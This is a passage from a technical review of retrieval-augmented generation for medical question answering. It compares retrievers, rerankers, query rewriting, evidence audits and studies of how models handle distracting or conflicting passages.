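Here r runs over the lists. A passage that ranks 1st in one list and 10th in the other scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. A passage that ranks 3rd in both scores 2/63 = 0.0317, so it ranks higher. The constant 60 gives nearby positions almost equal scores, so agreement between the lists counts for more than first place in one of them.

Reciprocal rank fusion can give too much weight to agreement between the two retrievers. A passage at the top of one list and missing from the other scores 0.0164, slightly less than a passage ranked 60th in both. If only the dense retriever finds a passage on "inflammation of the urethra", fusion may rank it too low. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (Li and Zhu, 2026) instead combines the similarity scores themselves, with a weight ratio of 3 to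 1.

### Reading question and passage together

A dense retriever compresses each passage into a vector before the question is known. A reranker, or cross-encoder, processes the question and the passage as one text, so every word of the question can affect how the model interprets every word of the passage. The model must run once for each question-passage pair, which would take far too long for millions of passages, so systems rerank only the best candidates from a first search.

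Jin and colleagues trained MedCPT's reranker on 18.3 million of the harder pairs, leaving out one-word queries and those whose exact wording appeared in every clicked article. They used articles that their retriever had ranked highly but users had not clicked as wrong answers. Passages like these, which look relevant but are not, are called hard negatives. Adding the reranker raised MedCPT's average from 44.3 to 51.0 and its score on BioASQ from 33.2 to 55.3.

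Stuhlmann and colleagues used MedCPT's reranker to reorder BM25's search results. GPT-3.5 answered 86% of their BioASQ questions correctly with the reranker, compared with 72% with BM25 alone, although recall rose only from 54% to 57%. Their system also discarded passages that the reranker scored as irrelevant, so much of the gain may come from giving the model less irrelevant text. On the full PubMed collection, accuracy fell from 90% to 87% and the time taken rose from 1.9 to 2.6 seconds when the system reranked 100 candidates instead of 50.

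### When the right passage does not resemble the case

Reranking can only reorder what the first search found, and that search often finds little of use when the question describes a patient, because the passage needed to answer it may describe a disease. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has never menstruated and has normal breast development but no uterus. The diagnosis is Müllerian agenesis, but the question does not contain that name. Androgen insensitivity syndrome produces nearly the same signs, so passages about it match the description about as well. The patient's chromosomes and testosterone level distinguish the two conditions, but they are a small part of the text.

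*R2MED* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests retrievers on 876 queries of this sort. A document counts as relevant if it supports the answer, which the query does not state. GPT-4o scored the candidate documents for relevance, and medically trained reviewers then checked the data. The best of 15 retrievers, NV-Embed-v2, had an nDCG@10 of 31.4, although it scores 63.2 on a general benchmark. BM25 scored 15.1 and MedCPT scored 9.0. When the retrievers searched textbook passages for diagnosis questions from MedQA, BM25 scored 2.6 and the best retriever scored 19.9.

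Rerankers improved the results of weak retrievers, especially when they had only ten candidates to sort. But none of the three that Zhang and colleagues tried improved on NV-Embed-v2's order, and in some settings they made it worse. A reranker trained to score similarity has the same weakness as the retriever.

Searches work better when the question and the document describe similar patients. For *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions from published case reports, then changed details such as the patient's age, replaced medical terms with synonyms and added unrelated illnesses. Retrievers had to find the original report among 53,617. Most of the 15 retrievers tested ranked it first less than half the time, but it was nearly always in the top 100 to 1,000. With five reports from the best retriever, GPT-5.2 answered about 82% of the questions correctly, up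 from 56% without retrieval. Every patient in the test closely matches one in the collection, which makes the test easier.

### Searching with a guess

One remedy is query reformulation, in which a model rewrites the question in the language of the documents before searching. Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, asked the model for 8 to 12 keywords in textbook style. It turned a long story about a seven-year-old whose asthma gets worse when flowers bloom into "allergic asthma pollen exposure Th2 IL-4 IgE class switching mediator". The question was which mediator is involved, so the rewritten query already contains a guess, IL-4.

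HyDE, short for hypothetical document embeddings, makes the guess explicit. A model writes a passage that might answer the question, and the retriever looks for real passages that resemble it. Some of the invented details may be wrong, but the text has the vocabulary of a textbook or paper and usually names a disease. A variant, Query2Doc, adds the invented passage to the question instead of replacing it. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on their difficult queries (nDCG@10):

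| Text used for the search | BM25 | BGE-large | NV-Embed-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question as asked | 15.1 | 17.0 | 31.4 |
| HyDE, written by Qwen2.5 7B | 26.4 | 24.0 | 32.7 |
| HyDE, written by GPT-4o | 37.7 | 28.6 | 39.4 |
| Query2Doc, written by GPT-4o | 35.9 | 30.7 | 41.7 |

BM25 overtook the best dense retriever when it searched with a passage written by GPT-4o and the dense retriever searched with the plain question. BM25 matches words, which works well once the query contains the right disease name.

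A model can also reason about the case before the search. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a medical system called RAR², in which the model first writes out its reasoning to identify what knowledge the case requires, and the system uses this reasoning to guide both the search and the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a related approach, in which models reason first but only their final answer becomes the query. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 41.4 with NV-Embed-v2, two points more than GPT-4o with HyDE. Another model's score rose from 36.8 to 38.2 when it could run searches while reasoning.

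The method depends on the quality of the guess. Zhang and colleagues compared six models and found that those that named the right answer more often also retrieved better passages. Six models are too few to prove that better guesses cause better retrieval, but there is a clear mechanism. If the draft names the wrong disease, the retriever returns accurate passages about that disease, and these may seem to confirm the mistake. The method is therefore likely to help least with questions the model can't answer from its parametric knowledge, which are the ones that need retrieval most.

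Searching with a drafted answer, as HyDE does, can be worse than searching with the question. When Kim and colleagues used MedCPT as the retriever and Qwen2.5 7B to answer BioASQ's yes/no questions, HyDE lowered accuracy from 60.5% to 42.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. They attribute such drops to drafts that drift towards a plausible but wrong interpretation, but this is probably only part of the explanation. BioASQ questions closely paraphrase particular abstracts, so the original question is already a good query. HyDE also raised accuracy on the same questions from 46.8% to 65.2% with BM25 as the retriever and Llama-3 8B answering.

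### Steering away from the likely mistake

Kim and colleagues propose a method called Contrastive Hypothesis Retrieval, modelled on the way doctors rule out similar diseases. A model writes two short texts: a target hypothesis H⁺, which describes the likely answer, and a mimic hypothesis H⁻, which describes the most plausible wrong one. The score of a passage is

$$S(d)=\text{sim}(d,H^{+})-\lambda\cdot\text{sim}(d,H^{-})$$

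where sim is the cosine similarity of the vectors (the inner product after scaling each vector to length 1) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one passage has similarities of 0.8 to the target and 0.6 to the mimic, and another has 0.7 and 0.3. A search with the target alone prefers the first passage. With λ = 1 the scores are 0.2 and 0.4, so the second wins.

One exam question describes a 65-year-old man with a tremor, stiffness and a shuffling gait whose symptoms improve on an antiviral drug. The answer is amantadine, which began as an antiviral and also treats Parkinson's disease. The target hypothesis described Parkinson's disease and its usual treatment, levodopa. Searching with this hypothesis alone mostly returned reports of drugs that had caused such symptoms, and the answering model output ribavirin, a typical antiviral. The mimic hypothesis described a viral brain infection.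 Subtracting it returned passages on amantadine's two uses, and the model answered correctly.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over MedQA, BioASQ and the medical part of MMLU, with MedCPT as the retriever.

| Answering model | Question as asked | HyDE | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 38.2 | 47.7 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.0 | 48.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 60.9 | 54.7 | 68.1 |

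The method changes which passages the model receives. In 85% of 587 cases where it led to a right answer and HyDE led to a wrong one, the two methods' top five results had no passages in common.

When the hypotheses are nearly the same, subtraction removes the useful signal too. Kim and colleagues trace about 23% of the method's failures to this. To fix it, they shrink the penalty as the hypotheses become more alike, for instance by setting λ = 1 − c, where c is their cosine similarity. That version raised Llama-3's average from 55.0% to 59.1%, and a smoother curve raised it to 59.8%.

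These gains are hard to translate into practice. A model with 72 billion parameters wrote the hypotheses after seeing the answer options, while models with 7 to 9 billion answered the questions. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model's knowledge, which influenced the choice of passages. The comparison also lacks a no-retrieval baseline, so it ranks the search methods without showing whether retrieval improved the answers. If the larger model mistakes the true diagnosis for the mimic, the subtraction steers the search away from passages that could correct the error. A physician reviewed 50 pairs of hypotheses and found an invalid target in three, which the researchers excluded from their analysis of the pairs' quality.

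### Which parts of the pipeline earn their keep

Sultana and colleagues compared 40 pipeline designs on the 1,273 MedQA questions, using medical textbooks as the collection to search. They retrieved up to 150 candidate passages and kept at most six for the prompt. The table shows results for Med42, an 8-billion-parameter model adapted to medicine.

| Design | Answers directly | Reasons step by step |
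|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 55.5% | 59.7% |
| Dense retrieval | 59.1% | 57.1% |
| Dense, reformulation and reranking | 60.5% | 60.3% |
| Dense plus BM25, reformulation and reranking | 59.3% | not tested |

For a model that answers directly, plain dense retrieval added 45 correct answers, and reformulation and reranking together added another 18. Reranking raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points and reformulation by 0.9, averaged over matched designs. Most differences between individual designs are too small to trust, because each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly three points. The best design's gain over no retrieval is statistically significant (p = 0.0003).

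When the model reasoned step by step, the best retrieval design's advantage shrank to 0.6 points, a difference easily explained by chance, and plain dense retrieval lowered accuracy. Reasoning took over half an hour longer than the best retrieval design for the full set of questions, so retrieval reached about the same score faster. The other model, Gemma3, gained at most three points from retrieval and lost two in the worst designs. How the textbooks were split into passages also mattered. In preliminary tests, fixed-length passages that ignored the textbooks' structure gave results close to those without retrieval.

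Adding BM25 through reciprocal rank fusion lowered scores by 1.9 points on average. Li and Zhu found the opposite with Llama-2 13B. Across the general MMLU test, PubMedQA and a set of tasks that involve finding names in text, their best design averaged 47.5 with both kinds of search, 46.6 with dense retrieval alone and 40.9 with BM25 alone. They searched PubMed, Wikipedia and 1.3 million other books and documents instead of a small set of textbooks, and they merged scores instead of ranks. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so a developer needs to test the combination on their own collection.

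The two studies agree more about changing the query. In Li and Zhu's design, searching with the question plus a draft answer scored 47.5, compared with 45.2 for a rewritten question and 43.5 for the original question. The draft answer added about three seconds per question.

### Training a retriever on hospital records

Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and local phrasing that published papers lack. In *Improving Retrieval Augmented Generation for Health Care by Fine-Tuning Clinical Embedding Models*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) adapted a general multilingual encoder to 400,000 German documents from University Hospital Essen, including discharge letters and radiology reports. They split the documents into passages of at most 450 characters and used a language model to write five questions about each. After filtering, they had 11 million question-passage pairs for training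 and testing.

In a search through 173,933 passages from 26,358 patients, the adapted encoder raised mean average precision from 0.14 to 0.27. This measure averages the precision at the position of each relevant passage, first within each query and then across all queries. An encoder trained on records with the identifying details replaced reached 0.25, so a hospital can share such a model with little loss of accuracy.

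Adapting the encoder barely improved answers drawn from a single patient's record. Their similarity to reference answers, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.778 to 0.781, and the researchers did not test whether that difference was more than chance. One patient's record typically has fewer than 30 passages, and the unadapted encoder already found most of the passages needed. The training therefore looks more useful for finding similar patients across a hospital than for answering a doctor's question about one patient.

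Even the larger gain should be treated with some caution. The test kept only questions that the language model had written for more than one passage, which favours generic ones such as "What is the diagnosis?" The same model had written the training questions, so the encoder may have partly learned that model's style. A physician who checked 200 training pairs found that 24% contained a medical error or an answer the passage did not support. Arzideh and colleagues also did not compare their encoder with BM25, which needs no training and handles a hospital's abbreviations well when the question uses the same ones.

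## From retrieved passages to an answer: what the model uses, ignores and misreads

A relevant passage improves an answer only if the model picks it out of the prompt and reads it correctly. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) asked 18 medical experts to check each of these steps separately. Conventional RAG made the answers of both models they tested slightly less accurate and less complete.

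### An audit of 800 answers

Half of the 200 questions came from patients who had written to doctors online, and half from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieval. With retrieval, the models received the top 16 passages that MedCPT found in the MedRAG collections and some clinical guidelines.

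The researchers split expert-written reference answers into must-have statements, each a single fact that an adequate answer needs. The patient questions came with a list of these facts, and GPT-4o wrote the lists for the exam questions. Together the lists held 1,924 facts, nearly ten per question. The experts compared every passage with every needed fact for its question and traced each citation to the passage it came from. They also marked each statement in the answers as true or false and noted which needed facts each answer contained. They made 80,482 judgments in all, without knowing which answers had used retrieval.

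Much of the evidence was missing before the models wrote anything.

| | Patient questions | Exam questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the top 16 | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Needed facts that at least one passage supports | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

Results were worse on exam questions, probably because they include long patient histories. BM25 beat MedCPT in Stuhlmann and colleagues' test, but no retriever was consistently best when Kim and colleagues tried BM25 and a newer encoder on five sets of exam-style questions.

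The models then made limited use of what the search had found. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages cited by GPT-4o and 43.0% of those cited by Llama were relevant. Random citation would have given about 22%, so the models did favor relevant passages somewhat. But GPT-4o cited only 48.5% of the relevant passages in its prompt, and Llama only 27.4%. The passages GPT-4o cited supported 30.6% of the needed facts, and those Llama cited supported 22.1%.

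References that matched none of the retrieved passages made up 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's. When the researchers looked up a sample, they could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed.

### Errors that came in with the passages

With retrieval, the share of answers with no factual error fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. The share of statements that were true fell by less than two percentage points for both models, but an answer had about 20 statements, and a single false one counted against the whole answer. If each of 20 statements independently has a 98% chance of being true, 67% of answers will have no errors, compared with 54% if the chance is 97%.

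GPT-4o's six-point drop is 12 answers out of 200, and chance could account for much of it. If 40 answers had switched between right and wrong, for example, the margin of error would be about six points. Accuracy also fell on a larger set of 308 exam questions, from 71.1% to 70.5% for GPT-4o and from 49.4% to 45.8% for Llama. Conventional RAG clearly brought no benefit here, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

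Retrieved passages can introduce errors into answers. One patient asked, "Is poison ivy contagious between people?" The retriever returned text about the DC Comics character Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama then described the character instead of the plant. Another question was how long this year's flu usually lasts. Both models gave the length of the illness without retrieval, but gave the length of the flu season when the prompt included passages about past epidemics.

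Other errors came from passages on the right subject. Asked for the safest amount of Advil (a brand of ibuprofen) to take at one time, GPT-4o with retrieval answered 400 mg. Several retrieved studies had used 400 mg as the standard single dose for adults, but they did not establish that it was the safest. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal, but with retrieval it called the level abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to the question. A filter that could easily remove the comic-book text would probably keep the ibuprofen studies, because they are about the right drug and the right kind of dose.

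Statements that cited a relevant passage were true more often than those that cited an irrelevant one. The gap was small for GPT-4o (97.1% against 95.2%) and larger for Llama (94.0% against 85.3%). Irrelevant passages may not have caused all of this difference, because when a subject is obscure, it is harder both to find relevant passages and to answer the question.

### Facts that retrieval pushed out

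Retrieval also led the models to omit facts. Kim and colleagues grouped the needed facts by what had happened to the evidence for them, then compared how often each model stated them with and without retrieval.

| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 57.1% |
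| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% | 58.8% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% | 56.4% | 46.7% | 39.4% |

The bottom row, which covers facts the search found nothing to support, is the most informative. Llama could state these facts from parametric knowledge, but its rate of doing so fell by more than seven points when its prompt contained passages about other things.

A rough calculation shows why the losses outweighed the gains for Llama. Of every 100 facts the answers needed, Llama cited support for about 22, and its answers gained about one of these. The search found no support for about 59, and the answers lost about four of those. For GPT-4o, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

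The top two rows are harder to interpret than the bottom one. A model that states a fact is likely to cite a passage for it, so sorting facts by citation partly sorts them by outcome. The bottom row avoids this problem because the retriever determined which facts belonged there before the model wrote anything.

The audit does not establish why models drop these facts. Kim and colleagues suspect that the other passages distract the models. The models may also be summarising the documents instead of answering the question, and so leave out facts that the documents don't contain. In either case, the usual checks for hallucination would miss the omissions because they examine only the sentences in the answer.

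### Two repairs

Kim and colleagues then tried to fix both the search and the choice of passages. They had the retriever search with the model's written reasoning instead of the question. On MedQA questions, this raised the share of passages that a filter classified as relevant from 13% to 32%.

The filter is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the experts' relevance labels for 3,200 question-passage pairs. It removes passages that lack the needed information before the answering model receives them. In cross-validation, which tests a model on examples held back from training, the filter kept 66% of the relevant passages, and 59% of the passages it kept were relevant. GPT-4o without such training was too strict, keeping only 32% of the relevant passages.

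The researchers tested the two repairs together on 2,374 questions from five exam-style test sets and on 1,278 published cases from the *JAMA* medical journals. The cases ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. None of these questions was used to train the filter. The systems retrieved 32 passages instead of 16. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with models ordered by their exam score without retrieval.

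| Model | Exams: no retrieval | Exams: conventional | Exams: repaired | JAMA: no retrieval | JAMA: conventional | JAMA: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9 | 56.0 | 60.5 | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0 | 66.7 | 68.6 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2 | 69.9 | 73.3 | – | – | – |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4 | 70.3 | 72.0 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1 | 70.7 | 73.3 | – | – | – |
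| GPT-4o | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3 | 75.6 | 77.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2 | 76.2 | 77.2 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 81.5 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

The repaired system beat conventional RAG with all nine models, but how it compared with no retrieval depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B gained 6.6 points over no retrieval on the exams (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 8.6), and Llama-3.1-70B gained 2.6 (1.0 to 4.2). With conventional RAG, the same models gained 2.1 points (0.0 to 4.1) and 0.7 (−1.0 to 2.3). If the intervals for the other models are about as wide, most of their gains over no retrieval are too small to distinguish from zero.

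GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the test, did best without retrieved text. Conventional RAG lowered its score by 2.6 points on the exams and 5.0 on the JAMA cases, and the repairs recovered most of that loss. Strong models may have seen some of these public questions during training, which would raise their scores without retrieval and leave less for retrieval to add.

Searching with the model's reasoning improved exam accuracy more than filtering did. Compared with no retrieval, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 4.8 points, while filtering alone raised it by 3.9 and the two together by 6.6. For Llama-3.1-70B, searching with the reasoning added 2.4 points, filtering 1.0 and both 2.6, so filtering added only 0.2 points to the improved search.

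Gains were larger on hospital records. Both Llama models received the text of 2,019 dermatology consultations at Yale New Haven Health System, up to the point where the doctor states a diagnosis, and produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses. With the repaired system, the first diagnosis matched a documented one in 54.7% of cases for the smaller model and 64.0% for the larger, gains of 10.5 and 5.3 percentage points over no retrieval. Another language model judged whether diagnoses matched. In a blinded comparison of 40 cases, dermatologists rated the first three diagnoses as appropriate somewhat more often with the repaired system, but Kim and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

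The omissions were measured more reliably than the drop in factuality. The experts agreed well on where citations came from (Krippendorff's alpha 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), fairly well on relevance (0.76) and completeness (0.74), and only moderately on whether statements were true (0.51, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.64). To learn whether the repairs worked for the expected reasons, experts repeated the audit on only 45 JAMA cases and checked the passages for 27 of them, with one judgment per item. All the systems searched only once, so the results may not apply to a model that can search again after a poor result.

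### Distraction by irrelevant text

Irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when it contains no false statement about the patient. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are easily distracted*, measured this by adding one sentence to each of the American exam questions in MedQA. GPT-4o wrote each sentence, using a medical term from a wrong answer option in a way that had no bearing on the case. Some sentences used the term in a non-medical sense, such as by giving the patient's zodiac sign as Cancer. Others applied it to a bystander, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

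One question is about the type of virus causing painful urination and red urine in a six-year-old boy. The likely cause is an adenovirus, which has double-stranded DNA. In the added sentence, the patient joked that the plot of a mystery novel was as twisted as a single-stranded DNA. GPT-4o called this hint "crucial" and chose the option with single-stranded DNA, although it noted that the virus it had inferred does not usually cause urinary infections.

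Across 29 models, the non-medical sentences lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 17.8 points and the bystander sentences by 1.3 to 17.9. Commercial models lost just under 4 points on average, and general open models lost almost 11. Models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose less accuracy. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information made no significant difference. *Evaluating the performance and fragility of large language models* (2025) reports a similar test with neurosurgery board questions, in which every model lost accuracy.

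The exam format may exaggerate the effect. Exam writers seldom include a detail without a reason, so a model trained on many such questions may treat an odd remark as a clue. The added sentences also all pointed towards a wrong option, unlike random irrelevant text.

However, irrelevant search results tend to be about similar diseases rather than random topics, as in the earlier example of Müllerian agenesis. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites previous research in which irrelevant passages that seemed related made answers worse, while random passages did not. Irrelevant passages from strong retrievers also caused more mistakes than those from weak ones. A better retriever can therefore return fewer irrelevant passages, but the ones it does return can be more harmful.

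Vishwanath and colleagues also tested retrieval directly, using MedCPT to find the paragraph in *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine* most similar to each question and adding it to the prompt. Most models became less accurate, with changes ranging from a loss of 10.3 points to a gain of 1.9. The book is a high-quality source, but they call the added text high-quality without having checked whether each paragraph was relevant to its question. In Kim and colleagues' audit, the passage that MedCPT ranked first was irrelevant for about four in five exam questions, although the system they audited searched a far larger collection.

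Models that lost more accuracy to the added sentences also tended to lose more to the textbook paragraphs, but only weakly. One loss explained about 17% of the variation in the other. Distraction is probably one reason retrieval lowers scores, but something else must explain most of the differences between models.

### When the passage and the model disagree

A passage can also contradict the model's parametric knowledge. The model then has to choose between them, and either may be wrong. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) created such conflicts in *ClashEval*. They collected 1,294 questions on six subjects, each with a document containing the answer. For 249 of the questions, the documents were drug-dose pages from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians.

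Wu and colleagues first asked each question without a document to record the model's own answer. They then supplied the document with either the original dose or that dose multiplied by a number between 0.1 and 10. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with a psychiatric disorder. Without the document, which gives the correct dose of 30 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It still answered 20 mg when the altered document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it adopted the document's dose when that was the original 30 mg or an altered 45 mg.

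Across the dataset as well, the further an altered value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. For drug doses, this protects least against the errors that are hardest to notice. A pharmacist would probably notice a tenfold error, but a 50% error looks plausible and can still harm a patient.

The model's confidence in its own answer also mattered. Wu and colleagues estimated this confidence from the probability the model assigned to that answer. When the probability was 10 points higher, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the document's answer, depending on the subject. The next table covers questions where exactly one of the two answers was right.

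| Model | Adopted a wrong document answer when its own was right | Adopted a right document answer when its own was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

These rates show that models differ in how well they distinguish correct passages from incorrect ones. Claude Opus accepted correct documents about as often as GPT-4o did, but accepted incorrect ones about half as often. The rates do not predict how often a current system will mislead users, because the models date from 2024 and real collections contain far fewer errors than Wu and colleagues planted.

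Models can also misread a correct document. With the unaltered page in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 86.3% of the drug questions correctly, compared with 57.8% without it. It answered the remaining 13.7% wrong even though the page contained the right dose. Adding four more documents to each prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 86.3% to 81.9% and Claude Opus's from 82.7% to 71.9%. But the extra documents also made GPT-4o adopt planted wrong values less often, in 38.3% of conflicts instead of 58.2%.

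### Documents that people really wrote

ClashEval's errors are artificial, whereas *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) uses real web pages that disagree about the same treatment. Its 920 pairs of pages cover 81 yes/no questions, such as whether coffee can help with weight loss. Experts determined the right answers from scientific evidence. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

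| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

When the prompt contained both a correct page and a misleading one, GPT-4o scored 13 points higher if the correct page came first. A retriever that finds both pages can therefore still change the answer by ranking the misleading one higher.

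The right answer in this test is "no" in 73.5% of cases, so a program that always answered "no" would score close to what the models scored when they had no page. The prompt also told the models to answer from the page provided, so a model that repeated a false claim from the page was following its instructions. Real systems often give the same instruction to prevent hallucination, but it only encourages answers that match the retrieved text, whether or not that text is true.

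### Why correction and error rise together

Suppose a model could not tell right passages from wrong ones and adopted the passage's answer in 90% of the cases where it conflicted with the model's own. The model would then correct 90% of its wrong answers when the passage was right, and lose 90% of its right answers when the passage was wrong. Making the model more or less trusting of passages would raise or lower both rates together.

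*HealthContradict* compared Qwen2.5-7B with Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, a version with additional medical training. The medical version scored higher than the original when given a correct page (87.6% against 76.7%) but lower when given an incorrect one (41.5% against 54.7%). It followed the page more closely in both cases. Meditron3-8B, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, did better than its original with both kinds of page, so training can make a model better at judging a text as well as more likely to follow it.

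Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how often each kind of conflict occurs. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = a \cdot p - b \cdot q$$

Here p is the share of questions where the model alone would be wrong and the passage gives the right answer, and q is the share where the model alone would be right and the passage gives a wrong answer. The model adopts the passage's answer at rate a in the first case and rate b in the second.

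In ClashEval, GPT-4o replaced its own wrong answer with a passage's right one about 90% of the time (a = 0.9), and its own right answer with a passage's wrong one about 60% of the time (b = 0.6). Suppose that passages give the right answer to 80% of questions and a wrong one to 20%. If a model with these rates answers 60% of questions correctly by itself, passages can correct it on 32% of questions (p = 0.4 × 0.8) and mislead it on 12% (q = 0.6 × 0.2). Retrieval then raises its accuracy by ap − bq = 0.288 − 0.072, or about 22 points. If the model answers 95% correctly by itself, p = 0.04 and q = 0.19, and the same passages lower its accuracy by about 8 points. It would still lose about 2 points if it adopted wrong answers at Claude Opus's rate of about 0.3.

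The numbers are invented, and real passages often give no answer, but the formula likely explains the results with GPT-5.4. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a passage to correct and has more right answers for it to spoil, so it needs better passages, or better judgment about them, to keep retrieval from lowering its accuracy.

### Attempts to improve the judgment

The wording of the prompt mostly changes how much a model relies on its passages. Wu and colleagues compared a strict prompt, which told GPT-4 to use only the document, with a loose one, which told it to use reasonable judgment as well. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 adopted the document's answer less often, especially when it had high confidence in its own answer.

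They also tried a method that uses the model's confidence directly. The model answers once with the document and once without it, and the system keeps the answer with the higher average token probability. Answers based on a document nearly always get high probabilities, so the better version compares percentiles instead, ranking each answer only against others given under the same condition, with or without a document. This version raised GPT-4o's accuracy on ClashEval from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors in which the model adopted a wrong answer from the document fell from 30.4% to 10.7%, while errors in which it rejected a right one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

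The method's benefit did not come only from making the model reject documents more often. When Wu and colleagues instead replaced answers at random until the model rejected correct documents as often as it did with the method, accuracy was only 57.5%. But the method requires access to the model's token probabilities, and it would make a model that is confidently wrong about an outdated treatment more likely to keep its error.

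A model's judgment is harder to restore when the evidence looks like a proper clinical trial. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) altered 203 questions that ask what a set of real trials found about a treatment. In both the questions and the trial reports, they replaced the treatment's name with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. The altered reports could then describe patients improving on any of these substitutes.

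Without the trial reports, the nine models often answered that the effect was uncertain. With the reports, they mostly gave the same answers as for the real treatment. When the treatment was toxic, up to 80% of the responses did not mention any problem in their reasoning. One model reasoned that a "SIM card" might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. Neither model size nor medical training made a consistent difference.

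This seems to contradict ClashEval, where models often rejected extreme values. Two differences between the tests could explain it. ClashEval changed one number, while Mo and colleagues changed every mention of the treatment, so their documents were consistent. In a case study of one small model, the internal representation of "toaster" came to resemble that of a real treatment after about six mentions. Mo and colleagues also asked what the given studies showed, so a model that reported a benefit from the toaster answered correctly, even if a careful doctor would have objected.

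Several remedies had little effect. Prompting the models to be sceptical produced more "uncertain" answers, but in every model the rate of these answers was less than 13 points higher for the altered trials than for the real ones. Mo and colleagues tried two other methods on two small models. In one, a separate model flagged implausible evidence in the prompt. In the other, the answering model first wrote an answer from parametric knowledge and then received that answer along with the trials. Both methods made the models mention the problem more often, but the models still tended to accept the evidence, even when told in the prompt that it made no sense.

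## Filtering passages, searching again and letting the model decide

Models tend to accept what their prompts contain, so conventional RAG depends heavily on its single search, which often finds nothing relevant. Developers can filter out weak passages before the model reads them, as Kim and colleagues did, or search again for better ones. In agentic retrieval, the model decides whether, what and how often to search. In *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains*, Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found only six agentic systems among 67 studies up to May 2025, so most of the evidence on medical search agents is recent.

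### Marking passages: Self-BioRAG

Self-BioRAG, which Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, is an early medical model trained to judge its own passages. As it works on a question, it outputs special tokens that record four judgments:

- whether the question needs a search
- whether a retrieved passage is relevant
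- whether the passage supports the answer fully, partly or not at all
- how useful the answer is, from 1 to 5

If the first token indicates that no search is needed, the model answers from the knowledge stored in its parameters. Otherwise MedCPT fetches ten passages from each of four collections (PubMed abstracts, full papers, guidelines and textbooks), and a reranker keeps the best ten overall. The model then picks the most useful evidence and answers from it.

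The judgments originally came from GPT-4, which labelled 5,000 examples. Jeong and colleagues trained a second model, the critic, to imitate those labels and used it to label about 120,000 examples. After filtering, they trained Self-BioRAG on 84,000 of these.

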